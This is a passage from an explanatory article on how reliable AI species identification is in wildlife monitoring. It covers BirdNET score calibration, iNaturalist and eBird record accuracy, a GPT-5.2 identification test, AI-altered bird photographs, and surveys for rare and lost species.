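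| Score | Chance that species A is correct | Chance that species B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.87 | 95% | 72% |
| 1.00 | 98% | 88% |

The project can accept less certainty for species B, have an expert check every detection, or leave the species out of its results. Raising the threshold further would only discard more correct detections.

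Symes and colleagues checked 200 clips that BirdNET had labelled as Canada goose and found that a label with a score of 0.72 had a 90% chance of being right. The clips came from a single day and from eight recorders within about 700 metres of each other, so the figure may not hold even for the same lake in another season. As with camera traps, the sample should cover the whole season and as many sites as possible.

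Requiring each detection to have at least a 95% chance of being right is stricter than requiring 95% precision overall. For species A, a detection at a threshold of 0.87 has a 95% chance of being right, and detections with higher scores have a better chance. If the detections are spread evenly over the scores, a threshold of 0.77 is enough for 95% precision overall, but detections near that threshold are right only 90% of the time. Overall precision is good enough for a graph of singing activity, but the chance for each detection matters more when a single one may decide whether a species goes on a site's list.

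### A field test in four countries

In *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights*, Sethi, Bick and colleagues (2024) calibrated BirdNET on 152,376 hours of sound from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil. With the location filter on, the model produced 627,995 detections of 379 species with scores above 0.80. The researchers kept the 136 species with more than 50 detections and dropped the other 243, which accounted for fewer than 3,000 detections but nearly two-thirds of the species list.

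For each remaining species in each country, experts listened to 50 random detections, which took 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers then tried thresholds from 0.80 to 0.99, rather than fitting a curve, and took the lowest one at which 90% of the checked detections were correct. They found such a threshold for 43 of 57 species in Norway, 33 of 51 in Taiwan, 19 of 19 in Costa Rica and 14 of 16 in Brazil. The abstract gives the total as 109 of 136 species, but seven species occurred in two countries, so the total is 109 of 143 tests, each covering one species in one country.

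Fifty clips are a small sample, so if 45 are correct, the true precision could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Choosing the threshold and measuring precision on the same clips also makes the precision look slightly higher than it is. Some of the 109 probably have a true precision below 90%, but a detection from this group is still far more reliable than one from BirdNET's default output.

Sethi and colleagues did not measure recall, which they call intractable on such large collections. As with camera traps, checking what the model reported does not reveal what it missed, and listening to every recording would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. A random sample helps with common birds, but if a bird sings for one minute in every 100 hours, someone would have to listen for 5,000 hours to collect 50 minutes of its song. Funosas and colleagues could measure recall because their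 collection was only 70 hours long and their experts had labelled every sound in it.

The perfect result from Costa Rica is therefore a poor guide to how much of the birdlife BirdNET found. Only 19 species there had enough detections to test, and Sethi and colleagues note that the real communities in Costa Rica and Brazil contain far more species. The detections were good enough to follow willow warblers north through Norway in spring and to show which Brazilian birds call at dawn and which at dusk, but they cannot show that a species was absent.

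### Using patterns over time

A single three-second clip leaves out information that a birdwatcher would use. If a woodpecker called clearly an hour ago, it is probably still nearby, so a faint call now is more believable. Singer, Hagge and colleagues (2024) built this reasoning into their thresholds in *Aggregated time-series features boost species-specific differentiation of true and false positives*.

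Recorders at 60 sites in a German beech forest captured 30 seconds of sound every ten minutes from March to June. An early version of BirdNET, with a score threshold of 0.1 and no location filter, produced 10.8 million detections. An ornithologist checked up to 225 clips per species, 25 from each band of scores, and could confirm 61 of the region's 110 breeding species.

For every checked clip, the researchers calculated statistics from the other detections of the same species at the same site, such as the highest score within nine seconds or the number of high scores within two days. A program searched for the rule with at most two conditions that best separated correct detections from incorrect ones. For the grey-headed woodpecker, only 64% of detections scoring above 0.82 were correct. When the rule also required another detection scoring at least 0.99 within 12 hours of the first, 95%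 were correct.

Rules of this kind reached a precision of at least 90% for 70% of the 61 species. A single threshold of 0.9 reached that precision for 48% of the species. Logistic curves like those above reached it for 56%, but gave no usable threshold for 31%.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For each species, the program chose among more than 14,000 possible rules, and Singer and colleagues appear to have measured the chosen rule's precision on the same clips they used to choose it. With so many candidates, some rules will fit a few hundred clips by chance.

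The method also discards birds that call only once, such as a migrant that stops for a few minutes, because they have no other detections to support them. This happens even if the one call was perfect. Repeated detections also don't help when the same mistake recurs, for example when a starling that imitates curlews nests beside the recorder. The method suits breeding birds that sing from the same territory for weeks, which Singer and colleagues were recording.

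### What high and low thresholds cost

A high threshold mainly misses birds that are far away or partly drowned out, because their songs get low scores. The share of birds missed can differ between the sites a survey compares. If traffic noise lowers the scores beside a road, a survey with a fixed threshold will detect fewer birds there than in a quiet wood with the same number of birds, and the road will seem to have reduced their numbers. Calibrating the threshold at each site does not fully fix this, because it evens out precision but leaves the difference in recall.

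A low threshold keeps more of the faint songs but leaves many detections to check. Checking all 10.8 million German detections at three seconds each would take about 9,000 hours. The recordings last only 5,760 hours, so listening to all of them would be quicker. If nobody checks the detections, false positives lengthen species lists and can hide the decline of a rare bird.

A low threshold makes most sense when a survey targets one or two species and experts can check every detection, as in many searches for threatened birds. In a general survey, the project should store every detection scoring above 0.1 with its score and apply thresholds afterwards, so that it can change them without running the model again. An expert should also label a small random sample of complete recordings to give at least a rough estimate of recall for the common species.

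### Using a curve in another region

In Norway, every checked detection of a common sandpiper or Eurasian woodcock with a score above 0.80 was correct. In Taiwan, Sethi and colleagues found that the same model's detections above 0.80 had a precision of 7% for the sandpiper and 0% for the woodcock. For five other species that occurred in two of the countries, precision was similar in both, so thresholds sometimes transfer. However, the scores did not distinguish those five species from the two with low precision in Taiwan.

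Sethi and colleagues list dialects, microphones, background sounds and differences between the experts as possible reasons. The base rate may matter too. Woodcock display noisily over Norwegian forests in spring, but they are in Taiwan only in winter, when they are mostly silent, so false positives could easily outnumber real calls there.

The logistic curve shows how large this effect can be. Suppose species A calls about seven times less often in a new region, while the sounds that BirdNET confuses with it are as common as before and both kinds of sound get the same scores as in the old region. The odds that a detection is correct are then seven times lower at every score. The curve uses the logarithm of the odds, so a falls by about 2, from −4 to −6, and species A now has the same curve as species B. A detection at the old threshold of 0.87 now has a 72% chance of being correct instead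 of 95%, and no threshold can restore the 95%.

Singer and colleagues warn that their rules, too, may not suit other regions, habitats or recorders. Large networks have to plan for these differences. In *TABMON*, Cretois, Rosten and colleagues describe a network of 108 recorders along a bird migration route from Arctic Norway to Spain. For selected species and sites, experts check a fixed number of clips from each band of scores, and the team intends to use the results to build calibration curves. Paid experts cost about one euro per clip, so checking 200 clips for each of 100 species would cost about €20,000, or €80,000 with separate curves for each of the four countries.

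Testing the old threshold first takes less work than fitting a new curve. An expert listens to 50 random detections above the threshold in the new region. If the precision is still 95%, six or more errors will turn up less than 4% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to fit a new curve. Fewer errors do not prove that the precision is still 95%, because a sample of 50 can easily miss a fall to 90%. The test also does not measure recall, which may have dropped even if all 50 detections are correct.

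## Accepting photo records from the public and answers from general AI models

A project that owns its cameras or recorders can test a classifier before relying on it. Photographs from the public arrive already identified, perhaps by an expert, a beginner or a model. Small conservation groups have also begun to ask general AI models such as ChatGPT to identify animals. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the identification is reliable enough to accept.

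### From a phone to a research database

A walker in Brazil might upload a photo of a land snail to iNaturalist. The app suggests a species, and if the walker taps it, iNaturalist stores it as the walker's identification. If another user agrees, the record becomes Research Grade, because more than two-thirds of the identifications match. *Community Science*, a study of small-mammal records, puts the median time to reach Research Grade at about four hours.

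iNaturalist sends its new Research Grade records every week to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species records. In *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain that the export covers records with any of three open licences, one of which is the default for new accounts. Each export includes corrections made since the last one, but not the history of identifications. A researcher who downloads the snail record from GBIF gets the species, date and place, but can't see that an app first suggested the name.

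### When a suggestion passes for a second opinion

The two-thirds rule works best when people identify a record independently. Anyone can identify records on iNaturalist, and an expert's vote counts no more than a beginner's. If neither a walker nor a second user can tell snails apart, and the walker enters the model's answer and the second user agrees because the name looks plausible, both votes are based only on the model's answer.

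*iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that users confirmed wrong names suggested by the platform's model, which typically suggested European or North American species even for animals in Brazil. The app now normally limits its suggestions to species expected nearby. This should prevent many such errors, but the app can still suggest the wrong species from the right region.

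In an invented example, a model names 1,000 snail pictures and gets 200 wrong, and the observers accept every suggestion. If the second users all examine the shells and catch 90% of the errors, 20 wrong names reach Research Grade along with the 800 right ones, an error rate of 2.4%. If half of the second users just click "agree", they let through 100 errors, and the careful half lets through another 10. The error rate is then 12%, but the records look the same in both cases.

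Correcting a wrong identification on iNaturalist takes more people than making one. If two users agree on a wrong name, one dissenting vote leaves that name with two of three votes. Research Grade requires more than two-thirds, so the record loses it. To regain it under the correct name, the record needs five correct votes against the two wrong ones, unless the first two users withdraw theirs. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one identifier describes recruiting one person after another to reach that majority on records whose observers left the platform years ago.

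### How accepted errors return as training data

iNaturalist retrains its model every month or two on photographs that its users have identified. The version released in January 2026 covered 112,613 species and other groups, according to loarie (2026), in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, a post on iNaturalist's blog. If users have labelled 30 pictures of one snail as another, the new model may learn that both kinds of shell belong to one species. It then suggests the wrong name more often, and the next walker accepts it.

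The usual accuracy test is unlikely to reveal this, because iNaturalist tests each version on Research Grade records that it kept out of training. If those records contain the same mistake, the test counts the wrong name as correct and the snail's real name as an error. Wrong labels matter most for species with few photographs. Thirty of them are a large share of 100 photographs, the minimum for including a species, but a tiny share of 100,000.

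Corrections also affect the next model. loarie notes that iNaturalist sometimes removes a species from the model after users correct misidentified records. Nobody seems to have measured how much accepted errors harm the model before they are corrected.

Other developers also train on these labels. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) introduced a large public training set that uses Research Grade names as ground truth. In a small earlier check, the names matched an expert's about 85% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether accuracy across the whole archive was closer to 85% or 95%, and they left the training labels uncorrected.

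### How often Research Grade names are wrong

iNaturalist has run several experiments to measure the accuracy of its records. Staff draw a random sample and ask users with experience of each group, and more recently of the country as well, to identify the records again. iNaturalist assumes that these validators are right.

In the first experiment, an estimated 95% of Research Grade records were correct (iNaturalist, *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct*). In the second, the figure was 97%, compared with 79% for records still waiting for agreement (iNaturalist, 2024). It was 95% again in the fourth, by which time the experiments had covered 12,464 Research Grade records (iNaturalist, *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway*, 2024). Callaghan and colleagues report that 1% of Research Grade records in a 2025 experiment were wrong and 8% were uncertain,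 so the validators confirmed about 91%.

The validators could see the names that others had given, and iNaturalist told those who had already identified a record to skip it if they stood by their answer. A validator's original identification could therefore also count as the check on it, which probably makes the records look more accurate than they are. But some "uncertain" records are correct. A forum user in *Accuracy Experiment* knew of validators who had confirmed only the genus because the subspecies was not their local one.

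The averages mostly describe common species in well-studied places. iNaturalist's accuracy estimates were high and most certain for common plants, insects and birds in North America and Europe. Even after four experiments, it had too few records of rare species (those with under 100 observations) to estimate their accuracy with confidence. In the first experiment, 6.25% of Asian records were wrong, but that was only three out of 48.

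Forum users who examined the charts from an experiment in early 2026 also found that accuracy was highest in North America and for species with more than 100,000 observations, and lowest for species with 100 or fewer. Accuracy was lower for fungi and protozoa than for most other groups.

The error rate for a single species can be much higher than the average. In *Community Science*, it was about 20% for northern flying squirrels, which look very similar to southern flying squirrels, especially from a distance. The error rate was close to zero for small mammals that are easy to recognise.

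For some animals, nobody can measure the error rate from photographs. *Evaluating the data quality of iNaturalist termite records* reviewed 2,201 termite records to genus at best, because identifying the species often takes a microscope. Nearly all the slugs of one family in the Brazilian study must be dissected to be identified. A species name on such a record may be right, but nobody can confirm it from the photograph, however many people agree. Filtering for Research Grade does not always help either, because Callaghan and colleagues note that in some cases records without it are about as accurate.

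### What Merlin checks on eBird

eBird, the Cornell Lab's database of birdwatchers' checklists, uses its model after the observer has chosen a name. When a user uploads a photograph, the model from Merlin, the Lab's identification app, checks it in the background. It suggests another species only if it has high confidence that the reported bird is not in the picture and that a different one is, and only if that other species is known from the region on that date, according to eBird.

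The observer's identification is then separate from the model's, unless it came from Merlin. The app's photo identification uses the same technology as the warnings, so the absence of a warning may only mean that the model gave the same answer twice.

The check also misses rare birds reported as common ones, because no message appears when someone reports a common bird and the picture shows a species unusual for the region. It does help keep false rarities out of the database, since Merlin can suggest a common species when someone reports a rare bird and the picture clearly shows the common one. eBird advises users to treat a suggestion like input from an experienced birder and to keep their own identification if they still believe it.

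Merlin can also identify birds by sound. Someone who hears a faint call, reads the name Merlin gives and reports it has added no evidence of their own. *Integrating images, sounds, citizen science and AI to assess the biodiversity* explains that Merlin uses place and season to narrow its candidates, so the name will usually fit both, and that fit proves little. A record that rests only on Merlin's Sound ID is best treated like a BirdNET detection. An expert can check it if the observer attaches the recording. Without a recording, it should not be used to decide whether a species is on a site's list.

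### ChatGPT and three animals in Colombia

A specialist app chooses from a fixed list of species, while a general AI model accepts any picture with a written description and can reply with any name. This appeals to groups without a taxonomist. One of them, Sembrandopaz, protects dry forest in Montes de María in Colombia, where armed conflict had disrupted ecological research. It put out camera traps in May 2026 and used ChatGPT for preliminary identifications. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes three of the animals photographed.

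In one case, a user asked ChatGPT to identify a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*. The prompt gave the country and described the animal's posture, triangular face, long tail and possible banding. ChatGPT suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, the cacomistle, a relative of the raccoon that lives from southern Mexico to Panama. The cacomistle has a ringed tail, so the mention of banding may have contributed to the error. Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto of EAFIT University identified the marsupial correctly.

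Scientists have known the armadillo *Cabassous centralis* for decades, but few verified photographs exist because it lives largely underground and is active at night. Paez Salamanca does not report what ChatGPT called it. ChatGPT gave the porcupine *Coendou vossi* an outdated name, because taxonomists did not describe it as a separate species until 2025.

Unlike SpeciesNet, a general model has no location filter, so it may use "Colombia" as one more clue without excluding species that don't live there. Users can look up the suggested species' range themselves, which would have ruled out the cacomistle in a minute or two.

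### The test on 10,000 photographs

Three animals are too few to estimate an error rate, so Paez Salamanca tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 Research Grade photographs, 2,000 from each of five vertebrate groups. All the species occur in Colombia, although the photographs could come from anywhere. Paez Salamanca told the model that each animal had been seen in Colombia and required it to give a family, genus and species every time, along with a confidence level of high, medium or low. GPT-5.2 named the correct species in 948 photographs, or 9.5%.

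| | Correct species, out of 2,000 | Share correct | Answers given with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 53 | 2.6% | 6 |
| Birds | 90 | 4.5% | 21 |
| Fishes | 81 | 4.0% | 8 |
| Mammals | 345 | 17.2% | 109 |
| Reptiles | 379 | 18.9% | 10 |

Many wrong answers were not in the correct family. For each family, Paez Salamanca calculated the percentage of wrong species names that still belonged to that family. The median was 31.2% for mammal families but only 1.8% for fish families. In the median fish family, 18.8% of the wrong answers were not fish.

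The confidence levels were little help. GPT-5.2 gave medium confidence to 8,357 answers, but at most about 11% of these were right, because the model gave only 948 correct answers in total. The 154 high-confidence answers may have been much better, but the paper does not give their accuracy. That figure would matter most to a group that wants to accept high-confidence answers and send the rest to an expert.

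### How far the 9.5% can be trusted

The 9.5% is GPT-5.2's accuracy when it had to name a species for every picture. A person required to do the same with blurred frogs would also guess often. GPT-5.2 might have been much more accurate on the pictures it answered if it had been allowed to decline the others. For many purposes, "a catfish" would have been a correct and useful answer. Paez Salamanca calls the design a stress test and recommends that real projects let the model decline or name a broader group.

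The sample was also harder than everyday use. Within each order of animals, every genus, obscure or familiar, had the same chance of selection. Most people's wildlife photographs show common species, on which the model would probably do better.

Wrong Research Grade labels explain little of GPT-5.2's poor result. If 5% of the labels were wrong and GPT-5.2 had identified all of those pictures correctly, its true accuracy would be only 14.5%. If 20% were wrong, the rate for northern flying squirrels, its true accuracy would be at most 29.5%.

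It is harder to explain why the model mistook so many fish for other animals. Even a model that cannot tell two species of catfish apart should recognise a fish. The pictures may have been small or shown little of the animal, or something may have gone wrong when the software sent the images or matched the answers to the labels. Having a fish specialist identify a few hundred of the same pictures would help show whether the pictures or the model caused the errors, but the paper does not include this comparison.

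Paez Salamanca also found that accuracy rose with the number of Research Grade photographs of a species worldwide, except among amphibians, where the link was too weak to be sure of. Among mammals and reptiles, accuracy was also lower for recently described species. Both findings are plausible, but the paper's accuracy estimates for species with few photographs do not fit the raw counts. The estimate for mammals at the tenth percentile of photograph numbers is 41%, although GPT-5.2 identified only 17.2% of all mammals. If accuracy rises with the number of photographs, mammals with few photographs should fall below the overall figure.

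The statistical model gave confident answers more weight, but that weighting could raise the mammal average to at most 23%. The same mismatch appears in every group except reptiles, so the raw counts are safer to use.

GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the paper came out in November 2026. Paez Salamanca reports similar patterns for models from Anthropic and Google but gives no figures. Nobody seems to have published a test of newer general models on comparable pictures, so a group that wants to use a current model has to test it on its own photographs, as it would any other classifier.

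iNaturalist's specialist model had an average accuracy of 88.2% in a test reported in iNaturalist's *Journal archives for January 2025* (2025). The comparison with 9.5% is not a fair one. iNaturalist draws its test pictures at random from Research Grade records, which favours common species, and its model can use the location and has learned from pictures on the same platform.

The gap is still wide enough to cast doubt on Paez Salamanca's remark, quoted in *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026), that better identification is "not simply a matter of choosing a different AI application". Choosing a specialist model probably helps a great deal with well-photographed species, but such a model cannot name a species with too few photographs to be on its list.

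### Photographs that AI has altered

Anyone who identifies an animal from a photograph assumes that the photo shows the animal as it was, but AI editing tools can change its appearance in the photo without the photographer noticing.

In July 2026, newspapers reported a false sighting of a red-winged blackbird, a North American species, in central Brazil. The bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* reports that the photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and that the tool had added parts of a blackbird. According to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*, the picture had appeared on iNaturalist.

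The reports drew on *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* by the ecologist Alexander Lees and colleagues. eBird reproduces the commentary's figure, and according to the caption, Lees and colleagues made the blackbird themselves. They gave Google's Gemini 3 a genuine photograph of an oriole from the Macaulay Library, the Cornell Lab's media archive, with the instruction "make this look better". Reporters may have mistaken this demonstration for a real sighting, or Lees may have told them about a separate case. Either way, the demonstration shows that an ordinary request to improve a picture can change which species it shows.

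Lees and colleagues expect the altered bird to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. Collecting more votes on the identification offers little protection, because every voter sees the same altered picture. Smaller changes can also mislead. In another example from eBird, an AI tool removed the food from a grasshopper sparrow's bill, generated a new lower bill and added a dark stripe that the species does not have.

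The Next Web reports that users have flagged about 1,400 of the more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, roughly 600 of them as fully generated. That is about one image in 436,000, but it excludes AI images that nobody flagged. A user in the forum discussion *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* suspects that the flagged images are mostly the obvious ones. iNaturalist hides images flagged as fully generated and downgrades records with heavily manipulated images to "casual", which keeps them out of GBIF.

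eBird and the Macaulay Library accept cropping, exposure adjustments and moderate sharpening. They forbid AI "enhance" tools, replacing the sky and removing a branch in front of the bird. For sound recordings, they forbid noise reduction of any kind. Curators label a real but excessively edited file "Over-edited" and leave it public. They label a generated or unrecognisably altered file "Artificial", which removes it from public view. eBird treats a rarity record supported by a generated image as falsified. Because the archive also trains Merlin, an altered picture that the curators miss can affect later identifications as well.

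### Deciding whether to accept a record

One wrong record hardly affects a distribution model built from tens of thousands, as Callaghan and colleagues point out, but a record of a threatened species or an apparent range expansion needs much closer scrutiny. For such a record, the reviewer should start with the original file and ask what the observer has done to it. A blurred original is better evidence than a sharp picture from an AI tool. If only an AI-enhanced version exists, the reviewer should reject it as evidence, even if the bird looks perfect.

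The reviewer then checks the place and date. iNaturalist hides the exact locations of many threatened species by moving the public point to a random spot within a grid cell, which covers about 500 square kilometres at the equator. The point may lie in the wrong valley or habitat, so the reviewer needs the true location from the observer to judge whether the record is plausible.

The reviewer can then compare the record's place and date with the species' known range and season. A regional checklist or museum records are better for this than the app's map, because iNaturalist models its maps from users' records, which may include earlier mistakes. A record outside the known range may be a real discovery, so it should go to a specialist.

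The picture also has to show a feature that separates the species from its look-alikes, and the reviewer should record that feature. For many snails it is the opening of the shell, so a photograph of the other side is not enough. If no such feature is visible, the reviewer can accept the genus or family but not the species.

The reviewer also needs to know who identified the animal and whether they saw a suggestion first. The history on iNaturalist shows who gave each name and when, and an icon marks names chosen from the model's suggestions. A missing icon does not prove that the person saw no suggestion, because they may have read one and typed the name, so the reviewer may still need to ask. If the observer tapped the app's suggestion and a stranger clicked "agree", the record still has no independent identification. The Research Grade label can also be misleading. In December 2025, iNaturalist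 announced that it had fixed a fault that gave some records Research Grade for a subspecies without the required agreement, according to loarie.

The best second opinion comes from someone who can identify animals in that group and who names the animal before seeing any other answer, since seeing one can influence their judgment. A name from a general AI model should count as a suggestion, not a vote. Paez Salamanca recommends storing the model, prompt and date with the name, and removing coordinates from pictures of threatened animals before sending them to an outside service.

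The reviewer can then accept the species, accept a broader group, or leave the record unresolved until better evidence is available. The project should save a dated copy of the record with the decision, because iNaturalist users can change their identifications or delete their observations at any time.

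## Deciding whether a rare species is present or absent

False positives can make a rare species seem present where it is not, and missed detections can make it seem absent where it survives. Both errors are more likely than with common species, even if the classifier is good.

### Few examples and a low base rate

Models tend to give low scores to real pictures of rare species, partly because they have few verified photographs to train on, as with the armadillo *Cabassous centralis*. A model trained on 20 pictures of a species has examples of only a few poses and backgrounds. Training also favours common species, because a doubtful picture usually shows a common look-alike.

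Even with unlimited training data, a rare species' low base rate can make most reports of it false. Suppose 10 of a project's 100,000 images show the species, and the model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The model finds 9 of the 10 images that show the species, but it also wrongly reports the species in about 100 of the other 99,990. Only 9 of the roughly 109 reports are correct, a precision of about 8%.

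To reach 90% precision, the model could make only one false report in the 100,000 images. A local test of ordinary size cannot show whether it is that accurate. In a test on 1,000 images without the species, a model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of making no false reports.

A precision of 8% is manageable if somebody checks the reports. Checking 109 images takes about six minutes at the rate Hitchcock and colleagues measured, 3.2 seconds an image, though a blurred look-alike takes longer. The danger is that names enter a database unchecked. Sound collections are also much larger. Two million hours of recordings contain 2.4 billion three-second segments, so even a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 2,400 false reports of each species.

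### Threatened species in two million hours of sound

Allen-Ankins, Roe and Schwarzkopf (2026), in *Needle in a haystack*, searched a collection of that size for 74 threatened species (58 birds, 13 frogs and 3 mammals). The recordings were made at 63 sites between February 2019 and April 2022 by the Australian Acoustic Observatory, a network of solar-powered recorders that run day and night, with four at each site.

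For the birds on BirdNET's list, the researchers ran the model with a threshold of 0.1 and checked 400 detections per species at each site. For the frogs, the mammals and the other birds, they used a similarity search. BirdNET converts each three-second segment into 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, and similar sounds usually get similar numbers. The search compared every segment with one to four example calls of the species, and the researchers checked the 20 closest matches at each site.

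They found 41 of the 74 species at one site or more, and at least one threatened species at 52 of the 63 sites. The success rate fell with rarity: they found 64% of the species listed as Vulnerable, 48% of the Endangered ones and 33% of the Critically Endangered ones, of which there were only six. The 33 species they did not find may have been absent from the sites, silent or missed.

Where a species was present, a real call usually ranked near the top of the list:

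| | BirdNET | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of a species found at a site | 102 | 36 |
| Top-ranked clip was correct | 83 | 26 |
| At least one of the top 3 was correct | 90 | 31 |
| At least one of the top 10 was correct | 97 | 34 |

Checking ten clips per site would therefore have found 97 of the 102 BirdNET cases. The figures for the similarity search look better than they should because the researchers checked only 20 clips, so a species whose best call ranked 21st does not appear in the table. The odds of finding a species at a site were about 20 times lower with the similarity search, although species without a BirdNET label may also be harder to find for other reasons.

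The table also leaves out the sites where the species was not found. At some of them, BirdNET gave high scores to detections that all turned out to be false. Even at a score of 0.99, a detection of the median species had only an 83% chance of being correct. A high score is a good reason to listen to a clip, but it does not establish that the species is present.

### Two birds that had almost vanished

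The partnership Search for Lost Birds calls a species lost if nobody has confirmed it with a photograph, a sound recording or physical evidence for at least ten years. More than 100 birds meet that definition. Sound recorders suit the search for these birds because a recorder can stay in one place for months.

The plains-wanderer, a small ground bird of Australian grasslands, had not been recorded west of Melbourne since 1989. Smithsonian magazine's *Researchers Use A.I. to Find an Elusive and ‘Odd’ Australian Bird* reports that the conservation group Zoos Victoria put 35 recorders on nine properties there. Software searched tens of thousands of hours of recordings for the sounds most like the female's low "oom", and experts reviewed those clips and confirmed the bird at two sites. The software's precision hardly matters to that result, because one call that experts can confidently identify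 is enough to show that the bird is present.

The manumea, or tooth-billed pigeon, of Samoa is a harder case because its call closely resembles that of the common Pacific imperial pigeon. The last photograph of a wild manumea dates from 2013. In *An Automated Pipeline for Few-Shot Bird Call Classification*, Jana, Uili and colleagues (2025) used 20 recorders to collect more than 20,000 hours of sound over three years. Experts listened to 160 of those hours and found four segments they thought contained manumea calls.

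The team built a recogniser from one recording, less than five minutes long, with 36 calls from a single bird. They used Perch to turn each call into an embedding and took the median as a reference. They set the threshold low enough to accept 90% of the training calls. In a test on 7 manumea calls and 76 calls of other birds, the recogniser found all seven manumea calls. Its F1 of 0.778 implies that it also accepted four of the other birds' calls.

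Seven calls from at most two birds are too few to estimate recall precisely. A recogniser that finds only 65% of manumea calls would still find all seven about 5% of the time. The four errors are a bigger concern because they amount to a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, 10,000 calls of other birds would produce about 500 false reports.

The test was also easier than real conditions in the forest, because the team left out a recording on which its two experts disagreed. *An inadequate sampling of the soundscape leads to over-optimistic estimates* describes the same kind of problem in a study of two macaw species.

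In May 2025 the recogniser flagged 47 possible manumea calls in field recordings. Creative Collaboration's *How AI is locating an endangered bird species* (2025) reports that Matt James of the Colossal Foundation, which developed the recogniser with the Samoa Conservation Society, said they could now "definitively say" that they had identified the bird's calls and that funding had returned. The recogniser's output alone cannot support such certainty because the forest is full of imperial pigeons, and nobody seems to have published an expert verdict on the 47 calls.

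The experts' criteria have also changed. Mongabay's *Funding is needed to save Samoa's little dodo from extinction* (2025) reports that Moeumu Uili, who leads the fieldwork and co-authored the recogniser, no longer uses the number of coos in a sequence to tell the two pigeons apart. Older labels that relied on that rule should be rechecked.

A survey team reported five sightings in October and November 2025, according to Live Science's *Last of its kind dodo relative spotted in a remote Samoan rainforest*. These sightings are better evidence that the species survives than the 47 calls, although the birds disappeared before anyone could photograph them. Observers can also misidentify a bird seen briefly through binoculars in the rain, but not because another species has a similar call. The sightings do not confirm that the species made the 47 calls.

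### How much searching an absence claim needs

Although one confirmed record can establish that a species is present, no amount of searching can prove that it is absent. Suppose an animal passes a camera five times, and the model has a 0.3 probability of detecting it each time. If the visits are independent, the probability that the model misses all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

A high threshold makes this worse. If the five visits get scores of 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.78, a threshold of 0.3 gives a reviewer five pictures to check. A threshold of 0.8 gives none, so the survey table shows a zero, just as it would if no animal had passed the camera.

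If p is the probability of reporting each visit, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of at least one report is:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Probability of reporting each visit | Chance that five visits all go unreported | Visits needed for a 95% chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 29 |

The same formula works for surveys if p is the probability that one survey detects a species living at the site. *Optimizing the power of human performed audio surveys* applied it to the endangered Houston toad. Researchers recorded two breeding ponds in Texas from January to July for four years and had software search for the toad's call. More than half of the software's detections were false, so a person checked them all. The researchers then simulated what someone would have heard on short visits to the ponds.

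A random five-minute visit in the breeding season had a 6.3% chance of detecting the toads, so 47 visits were needed for 95% confidence. US guidelines required 36 visits over three years, which would miss the toads about 10% of the time. Choosing nights with the recommended weather raised the average chance to 8%, making 36 visits just about enough, but at the low end of the estimates, 70 were needed. Both ponds had many toads, and a small population would need even more visits.

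Listening for an hour instead of five minutes helped surprisingly little. If each five-minute period were independent, the chance of hearing a toad in an hour would be 54%, but it was only 12%. The toads called on some nights and not on others, so extra time on a silent night added almost nothing. Similarly, a camera pointing the wrong way can miss every visit, however long it runs. Surveying on more nights and from more positions is usually more useful than spending extra hours at one spot.

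A conclusion that a species is absent must also be limited to the area searched. *Guidelines for determining the likely presence and habitat usage of night parrot* (2024), from Western Australia's conservation department (DBCA), specify at least six nights of recording with little wind or rain. In those conditions, a recorder can detect parrots roosting within 200 metres. If it detects none, surveyors can conclude only that the birds were unlikely to be roosting near it at that time. A confident statement about a wider area requires recorders running simultaneously in all suitable roosting habitat within about 10 kilometres. Where there is too much habitat for that, DBCA recommends surveys over several years.

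A 95% chance of detecting a species if it is present is also different from a 95% chance that it is absent if the search finds nothing. If there was a 50% chance that the species lived at a site before the search, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 5%. If good habitat made the initial chance 90%, the same search lowers it to about 31%.

Nobody can directly measure the detection probability for a lost species. Science News' *This bird hasn't been seen in 38 years* reports that researchers searching for the purple-winged ground dove instead tested their method on three other rare birds. This can show that the equipment and software work, but the dove may call less often or more quietly than the birds in the test.

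### What location filters remove

Location filters remove some false positives before anyone has to check them. If a species does not live in a country, every report of a wild one there is wrong, so excluding its name loses no correct identifications. Sharma and Zhao give the example of SpeciesNet set to Australia, which will not return "lion" or "elephant" however high the score. They recommend leaving the filter on.

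The filter's quality depends on past records. BirdNET 2.4's filter uses eBird checklists. It works well in the Americas, Europe, India and Australia, but large parts of Africa and Asia have too few checklists, according to BirdNET's *Creating Your Own Species List*. The BirdNET project describes its newer Geomodel as a convenience for people who do not know the local birds. It says the model is not meant for conservation planning and recommends a list drawn up by experts instead.

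Filters also contain mistakes. In the forum discussion *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, a user complains that iNaturalist's model omits places where people have already found a species and extends other ranges by thousands of kilometres. According to *Taxonomy geofence update* (agentmorris, 2025), SpeciesNet's developers first corrected its filter in December 2025, after users reported errors.

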